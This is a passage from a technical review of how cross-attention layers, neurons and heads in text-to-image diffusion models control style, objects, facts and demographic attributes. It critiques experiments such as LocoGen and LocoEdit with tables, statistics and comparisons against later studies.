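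*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) contains the most extensive test of LocoEdit itself. It compares LocoEdit with UCE, a closed-form method that edits the key and value matrices of every cross-attention layer, on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and two sizes of Infinity. Infinity generates an image in successive steps of finer detail instead of removing noise. LLaVA, a vision-language model, classified the images by style and object. The table shows how often LLaVA did not find the style or object named in the prompt. The figures for unedited models are calculated from LLaVA's accuracy on their images.

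| Model | Style missing: unedited | LocoEdit | UCE | Object missing: unedited | LocoEdit | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% | 41% | 62% | 6% | 38% | 84% |
| FLUX | 68% | 66% | 67% | 5% | 36% | 87% |
| Infinity-2B | 61% | 81% | 69% | 4% | 86% | 72% |
| Infinity-8B | 37% | 80% | 77% | 4% | 89% | 75% |

LLaVA failed to find the requested style in 68% of FLUX images before any edit, so a 66% removal rate after editing is not evidence that the edit removed the style. Neither LocoEdit nor UCE measurably removed styles from FLUX, and LocoEdit barely removed them from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

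Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are a poor test of LocoGen's locations. Because these models use joint attention, the experimenters chose the layers by setting keys and values to zero, which led to layers 18–20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1–3 in FLUX. Layers that matter for following prompts in general may not be good places to remove a particular style.

Infinity is a fairer test because, like Stable Diffusion, it gives the same text embedding to all its cross-attention layers. On Infinity, LocoEdit removed both styles and objects more often than UCE, despite editing fewer layers. UCE's objective also includes a term that protects a list of other concepts, so the number of layers isn't the only difference between the methods.

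Editing fewer layers did not reliably reduce the side effects. Before a style edit to Infinity-2B, LLaVA recognised the requested object in 96% of images. This fell to 62% after the edit with LocoEdit and 74% with UCE. For Infinity-8B, it fell from 96% to 63% with LocoEdit and 69% with UCE. This is much more damage than the 2024 test on 320 prompts suggested, although the model, prompts and measure are all different.

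Repeated edits make the damage worse. When the experimenters removed ten objects one after another, a score combining removal and preservation of other concepts fell by more than 30 points for LocoEdit in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity-8B. The formula's regularizer may explain the drop. Each new edit treats the already edited weights as $\hat{W}$, so the regularizer keeps the model close to its latest version rather than the original. Putting all the prompt pairs into $X_o$ and $X_t$ at once avoids this drift.

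Removal is also incomplete. An automated attack that searches for prompts to bring back a removed concept succeeded 23% of the time against the edited Infinity-8B and 56% of the time against the original. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, LocoEdit made almost no difference (57% edited, 58% original).

### Why did the edits fail in DeepFloyd?

In DeepFloyd IF, LocoEdit produced images that no longer made sense. The published examples use prompts for Van Gogh's style, but Basu and colleagues report similar results for objects and facts.

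The researchers attribute LocoEdit's failure on DeepFloyd to the model's T5 text encoder. LocoEdit changes the mapping of only the last subject token. That token contains the whole name in CLIP, but in T5 other tokens can contain it too, including later ones that the edit misses. The researchers think mapping every token instead might destroy too much other information.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In CLIP, the end marker and the padding also carry the artist's name, yet the edits work. In T5, hardly anything follows the last subject token when a prompt ends with "Van Gogh", so the tokens that an edit could miss are mostly earlier ones, such as "house" and "style".

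An edit that misses some tokens should leave too much of Van Gogh's style in the picture, which doesn't obviously explain why the picture stops making sense. An incoherent picture suggests that the edit changed too much, or changed the wrong things. T5's vectors may overlap so strongly that an edit to "Gogh" shifts every word in the prompt, or a regularizer of 0.01 may be too weak for them. DeepFloyd also processes text and image in the same attention layer, so altered keys could change how much attention goes to the image. Nobody has tested these possibilities.

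The evidence points more to a fault in the edit than to the wrong choice of layers. When LocoGen gave the same layers a different prompt, DeepFloyd drew sensible pictures without the attribute, so changing the text these layers receive doesn't ruin the image, at least for those prompts. Staniszewski and colleagues also found a single DeepFloyd layer that controls the writing in images across hundreds of prompts. LocoEdit removed styles and objects in Infinity, though with considerable side effects. Infinity's text encoder, Flan-T5, is a version of T5, so a T5-type encoder doesn't rule out closed-form editing.

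The choice of layers may still be part of the problem. If the layers that control style in DeepFloyd really vary with the prompt, an edit to layers 12–14 could remove Van Gogh's style from one scene and leave it in another. But this would again explain only why some of the style remains, not why the images become meaningless.

A direct test would be to fit the edit to all the tokens of a single prompt. A prompt has at most 77 token vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, so the least-squares solution can usually map all of them almost exactly. The edited layers would then compute nearly the same keys and values as in LocoGen's swap. If the image came out well, the chosen layers would be fine for that prompt, and the remaining problem would be to keep the edit from affecting other prompts. If the image still made no sense, the changed weights must be interfering in some other way, perhaps through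 the empty prompt used for guidance.

### Silencing individual units

Basu and colleagues also asked whether a style depends on only some of the numbers that a controlling layer computes. In the selected style layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each token's key or value vector has 1,280 numbers, which they call neurons.

They wrote 57 prompts for six artists, including Van Gogh, Monet, Dalí and Picasso. To find the neurons for one artist, they put that artist's name into all 57 prompts and compared the results with the same prompts without any artist. As in LocoEdit, they used only the last subject token. For each neuron they computed a z-score, which measures how far apart the two groups are relative to their spread. A common form is

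$$z = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2/N_1 + \sigma_2^2/N_2}}$$

where $\mu$, $\sigma^2$ and $N$ are the mean, variance and number of prompts in each group. They ranked the neurons by the absolute value of $z$ and silenced the top 30, 50 or 100 while the model generated images. Even 100 neurons are only 8% of the total.

Silencing more neurons weakened the style, and the images matched the phrase "style of" plus the artist's name less closely. Image quality also fell, because the same neurons carry information about other attributes. Cywiński and Deja's sparse autoencoder is designed to avoid this problem by separating these mixed signals.

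The neuron test shows that part of a style's cue is concentrated in a small share of the neurons. It gives weaker evidence that these neurons are specific to an artist. The test prompts were among those used to choose the neurons, so the published scores don't show how well the choice works for new prompts. The test also doesn't compare the results with silencing 100 random neurons or the top 100 for another artist. If silencing Monet's neurons weakened Van Gogh's style as much as Monet's, those neurons would probably be for painting in general.

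## What can this kind of experiment not show?

LocoGen shows that giving a few cross-attention layers a different prompt can change an attribute of the image. It doesn't rule out that other layers could do the same, or show that the model stores the attribute in the selected layers. The evidence that the selected layers have a strong effect also depends partly on a small study with human raters.

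### The human study

Basu and colleagues used 11 prompts in this study: six for style, three for objects and two for facts. They generated three pairs of images for each prompt on each of four models. Each pair had one normal image and one made with the altered prompt in the selected layers. The five raters scored all 132 pairs from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete change).

The main result is that 92.58% of the ratings were above 1. The appendix describes this as a share of the 132 pairs, but no whole number of pairs gives that percentage. It matches 611 of the 660 individual ratings.

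| | Ratings | Above 1 | 3 or more | 4 or more | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 120 | 100% | 95.8% | 86.7% | 59.2% |
| Objects | 180 | 92.2% | 81.1% | 62.2% | 39.4% |
| Style | 360 | 90.3% | 63.6% | 37.5% | 13.9% |
| OpenJourney | 165 | 96.4% | 83.0% | 62.4% | 38.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 165 | 95.8% | 82.4% | 57.6% | 32.7% |
| SDXL | 165 | 90.9% | 69.7% | 49.7% | 31.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 165 | 87.3% | 61.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
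| All | 660 | 92.6% | 74.2% | 53.2% | 29.1% |

The 92.58% counts even a slight change as a success, while only about half of all ratings were 4 or 5.

The differences between the models could be due to chance, but not to the mix of attributes, because every model received the same prompts. The study gives no error bars, and five ratings of the same pair aren't independent. If the raters always agreed, the 43% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 would depend on just 33 pairs, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 60%, which would overlap with OpenJourney's interval of about 46% to 79%. If every rating were independent, the intervals would be 35–51% and 55–70%, and the difference would be clear. The correct intervals are somewhere between these two cases, but the study doesn't report how often the raters agreed.

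The prompts are another weakness. The list contains "a town in the style of monet" twice, so either one entry is a misprint or that prompt counts twice. Snoopy, Nemo, the cat and both offices also appear in the prompts for the LocoGen search, so the study gives little evidence of how well the selected layers work for new objects or facts.

The raters also knew what to look for. For style, the question was whether the named artist's style had decreased from the original image on the left to the modified one on the right. This could have encouraged them to see a change.

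### Missing comparisons

The most important omission is a set of control pairs in which randomly chosen layers received the altered prompt. Changing the prompt in any layer may alter the picture a little, so some of those pairs would probably also have been rated 2 or 3.

A later experiment on SDXL shows how much this comparison can matter. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (April 2026), Zaleska, Popek and colleagues generated 100 pictures of "the USA president" and steered them towards Barack Obama by changing the activations of self-attention layers. They compared three choices of layers:

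| Layers changed | Pictures steered successfully | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| 20 selected layers | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random layers | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 layers | 91% | 0.779 |

The selected layers clearly did better than the random ones, which still reached 51%. Some of these pictures may have shown Obama anyway, since SDXL often draws him for this prompt. Without the middle row, a reader could easily attribute the whole 83% to the choice of layers.

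The last column measures what else changed in the picture. LocoGen's human study didn't measure this, so a swap that removed Van Gogh's style and also moved the house could have received a 5.

LocoGen also never tested layers that aren't adjacent. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, testing every possible pair would take only eight times as many images.

### Why a low CLIP-Score can mean a damaged picture

A CLIP-Score compares two vectors, one that CLIP's image network computes from the picture $x$ and one that its text network computes from the prompt $T$:

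$$\text{CLIPScore}(x, T) \propto \cos\big(E_{\text{image}}(x),\, E_{\text{text}}(T)\big)$$

The score is a single number for the whole prompt. Suppose a house in Van Gogh's style scores 0.32, an ordinary painting of the same house scores 0.27 and a grey blur scores 0.15. To locate style, LocoGen selects the run of layers with the lowest score, so it would pick the layers that produced the blur.

The published examples show intact pictures, so intervening on the layers LocoGen selects doesn't ruin the image. But some image damage could still affect the ranking of layers and the size of the measured effect. LocoEdit's incoherent pictures from DeepFloyd would probably also score low for "Van Gogh", as would pictures that lose quality from silencing neurons.

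The results for facts are more reliable because they require the score to rise, and a damaged picture is unlikely to match "Joe Biden" better than an intact picture of another president. The rating scale also differed between attributes, since a 5 for a fact or an object required the picture to show a different person or object, but a 5 for style required only that the style had gone.

Also scoring each picture against "a painting of a house" would reveal most of this damage, because a blur would match that prompt much less well than an intact house would.

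### Control, exclusive control and storage

Descriptions of LocoGen's results often combine three different claims:

- These layers can change the attribute.
- Only these layers can change it.
- The model stores its knowledge of the attribute in these layers.

The experiments support the claim that these layers can change the attribute, at least for the prompts tested in the Stable Diffusion models, OpenJourney and SDXL. The evidence is strongest for facts and weakest for style, which often changed only partly.

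These experiments don't establish that only the identified layers can control style, objects or facts. The search returns only the best run of adjacent layers, and others may have come close. Captions in Basu and colleagues' appendix refer to "an unique layer" that controls each attribute, but they base this on example pictures. The same paper's causal tracing suggests that other parts of the U-Net can also determine what appears. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, copying in the clean activations of any one of many layers was enough to restore a cat on a beach.

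The claim about storage goes furthest beyond the evidence. LocoGen shows only where the cue for a style enters the image, but Basu and colleagues describe it as a way to find the layers where knowledge of an artist's style is stored, and *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) summarises their finding as concepts being concentrated in a few cross-attention layers. LocoGen would give the same result if the knowledge of what a Van Gogh looks like were in the text encoder's vector for "gogh", or in later convolutions that turn a signal from layers 8 and 9 into brushstrokes.

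Research on memorised pictures gives another reason to doubt that such knowledge has a single location. Diffusion models can reproduce some training images almost exactly, and several methods try to prevent this by finding and removing the weights responsible. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that these methods failed to remove the images without lowering the model's overall quality. Different methods also selected inconsistent sets of weights for the same image, and different text embeddings could produce the same image through very different activations. If even a single memorised picture has no clear location, a successful prompt swap is weak evidence that a whole style has one, although a style is much less specific than a picture and may behave differently.

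### When the prompt leaves the attribute open

LocoGen tests what happens when a prompt names an attribute. "A photo of a person" doesn't specify a gender, yet the picture usually shows a man or a woman. Zaleska and colleagues looked for the layers involved in attributes like this, which the prompt leaves unstated.

They generated pictures from general prompts and used a classifier to label each one, for example as a man or a woman. They recorded each layer's activations at every denoising step, averaged over all image positions. For each layer and step, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations. If a probe is accurate, information about gender is easy to read from that layer at that step.

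In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes were generally more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, with a peak near the middle block. We would expect this if the starting noise determines whether the picture shows a man or a woman. When the prompt is the same, a cross-attention layer has the same value vectors for both, and only the attention weights can differ. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that self-attention determines the gender by letting image positions exchange information, so that a hairstyle in one place fits the lipstick in another.

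The researchers then used the probes to steer the model. They took a probe's weights $\hat{w}$, scaled them to length 1 and added them to the layer's activations $H$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$H' = H + \alpha\,\frac{\hat{w}}{\|\hat{w}\|}$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the picture towards one gender and a negative $\alpha$ towards the other. The researchers chose the direction at random for each batch to balance the results. They left the first 15 steps unchanged because the probes were less accurate there.

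Disparity is the distance between the actual shares of each group and a reference distribution. With two genders and an even split as the reference, this is $\sqrt{2}$ times the deviation of either share from one half. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.564 for gender, which corresponds to a split of about 90% to 10%. Steering four self-attention layers reduced the score to 0.087, or about 56% to 44%. Steering two to four layers per direction reduced the score from 0.752 to 0.133 for age and from 0.558 to 0.266 for race.

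The four layers for gender are in the same blocks as cross-attention layers 7 to 10. LocoGen's layers for style and one of its two layers for objects and facts are also in this part of the network. The two studies therefore identify different kinds of layer in a similar region of the U-Net.

A direct comparison within the same blocks also favoured self-attention:

| Attribute | Disparity without steering | Steering after cross-attention | Steering after self-attention |
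|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 |

The advantage was less consistent when the researchers fine-tuned the layers instead. Training self-attention worked better for gender (0.463 against 0.535), but training cross-attention worked better for age (0.681 against 0.770) and race (0.449 against 0.524). *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) also steers cross-attention to make pictures fairer, so cross-attention is still a usable place to intervene even when the prompt doesn't state the attribute.

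In one fine-tuning test, Zaleska and colleagues made a comparison that LocoGen lacks: they fine-tuned either selected cross-attention layers or random ones. To select the layers, they gave one layer at a time a prompt that named the attribute and chose those with the strongest effect. Fine-tuning the selected layers reduced the disparity more for all three attributes. For race, it fell from 0.558 to 0.485, compared with 0.537 for random layers. This suggests that prompt swaps find useful layers. But the random layers still achieved between 29% and 45% of the selected layers' reduction, and all the reductions were small.

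### Do stated and unstated attributes use different mechanisms?

Zaleska and colleagues argue that a model's activations differ depending on whether the prompt named an attribute or the model added it unprompted. They trained probes to tell the two cases apart. On new pictures, accuracy ranged from 57% for "a sad person" to 89% for "a younger person", where chance is 50%.

These figures show that the activations differ, but they don't show that the mechanism differs. Adding a word to the prompt changes the text input to every cross-attention layer, so the activations are likely to differ somewhat even if the same layers control the attribute in both cases.

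Another result in the same paper suggests that requested and unrequested gender share a mechanism. Probes trained on prompts that named the gender reduced the disparity about as well as probes trained on general prompts (0.087 against 0.089), although they changed the pictures more. The direction that separates a requested man from a requested woman can therefore also change a person's gender when the prompt doesn't specify it. The paper's main result for gender apparently comes from the named-gender probes, since it matches their figures on all four reported measures.

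The layers through which a prompt specifies an attribute need not be the ones that determine it when the prompt leaves it open. The word "woman" affects the image through cross-attention, but a prompt that doesn't specify gender has no such word. The same limit applies to LocoGen's results on facts. For "a photo of the USA president", SDXL typically draws Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden, depending on the noise. LocoGen finds layers through which the name "Joe Biden" can change the face, but it doesn't find where in the model the face is determined when the prompt gives no name.

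Probes and prompt swaps also measure different things, so they can select different layers without contradicting each other. A probe shows that information about a choice is present in a layer, but not that the model uses it there, since the layer may only carry it forward from an earlier one. A prompt swap shows that different text changes the picture, but not what the layer normally does. Steering adds an intervention to the probes, which shows that changing a layer is enough to alter the attribute, but not that the model normally makes the choice there.

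The evidence from other models is more limited. In SANA, Zaleska and colleagues selected 6 of 20 self-attention layers for gender. They report no disparity score, but their example pictures show fewer changes to the background than with all 20 layers. In FLUX, steering ten layers raised the share of women from 61% to 98%, or the share of men from 39% to 95%. FLUX uses joint attention, so this result can't show whether self-attention matters more than cross-attention.

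### Is a whole layer the right unit?

A cross-attention layer contains several parallel attention heads, and LocoGen replaces the text embedding for all of them at once. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two consecutive layers contain 16 of the model's 128 heads. LocoGen can't show whether all 16 matter for Van Gogh's style or only two or three.

Individual heads seem to have different roles. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (2024), Park, Ko and colleagues ranked the 128 heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by their relevance to 34 concepts, such as animals, materials and image styles. They checked which concept's words each head matched most strongly at every step as the model generated 2,100 pictures.

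They tested the ranking by multiplying each head's attention to the prompt's words by −2, one head after another. When they started with the heads most relevant to materials, an object stopped looking like copper after 11 heads. When they started with the least relevant heads, this took 71. In SDXL, which has 1,300 heads, a sofa disappeared after they changed the 211 most relevant heads, compared with 711 when they started with the least relevant.

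The experiment compared the two orders with each other and with a random order, so general damage to the picture can't easily explain these results. However, the factor of −2 reverses a head's response to the words instead of just removing it, so the numbers don't show how many heads a concept normally needs.

A head can also respond to one meaning of a word more than another. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) used a prompt about a mouse and other office objects, and the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The 30 heads most relevant to animals focused on the animal, and the 30 most relevant to electronics focused on the device. For pictures of single animals, the 30 most relevant heads also outlined the animal better than all 128 together, with an overlap of 0.78 compared with 0.75. The 30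 least relevant heads reached only 0.62. These results don't show what the picture would lose without particular heads, because they only measure where the heads direct their attention.

The closest head-level counterpart to LocoGen's style result is *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Bae, Jo et al., 2026), a study of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The study compared prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style" and ranked heads by how much their output would change. It then scaled the output of the top 20 of the model's 195 heads to weaken or strengthen Van Gogh's style.

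The top 20 heads could come from any of the 16 cross-attention layers, not just from adjacent ones. LocoGen's layers 8 to 10 contain 60 of the 195 heads, so about six of the top 20 would fall there by chance. The two methods would agree well if nearly all 20 were in those layers, but if only six were, LocoGen would have found one effective place to change a style that many layers contribute to. The published account doesn't give the heads' positions.

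Even a head may be too coarse a unit. Bae and colleagues multiplied each head's value matrix by its output matrix and split the product into directions using singular value decomposition, a way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts. The styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso activated different directions within the same heads, with some overlap between Van Gogh and Monet. Some heads that ranked low overall may still contain a direction that matters for a style, so the researchers selected directions from every head.

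Removing the top 15–20% of directions eliminated nudity in the paper's examples, while removing more than 30% could degrade the whole picture. On one benchmark of prompts designed to produce nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing 20% lowered the share of images containing nudity from 25% to 4%. On the hardest benchmark, the share fell only from 98% to 41%. Like LocoGen's layers, these directions are a small part of the network, but they can be spread across all its cross-attention layers.

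In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) remove one word from a prompt, keep the starting noise fixed and measure how much each head's use of the remaining tokens shifts. They report that heads specialise across denoising steps, whereas Park and colleagues found that the relevance of heads to a concept changed little from step to step. The studies use different measures, so both findings could be right. Removing a word changes the input to every head at once, so a large shift shows that a head reacts to the word but doesn't show that the picture depends on that head.

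Interventions on single heads come closer to showing such dependence. *Patch Explorer* (2025) is an interface that lets users change individual heads, for example to add a unicorn's horn to a horse. *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) found that disturbing some single heads in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX changed the picture's lighting, structure or colour.

A whole layer is therefore a practical unit for changing a prompt or editing weights, but probably too coarse to describe how the model represents a style. LocoGen could also be used on individual heads, because each head has its own part of the key and value matrices. For example, an experimenter could give one head in layer 8 the prompt "a painting" while the other seven still receive the Van Gogh prompt.
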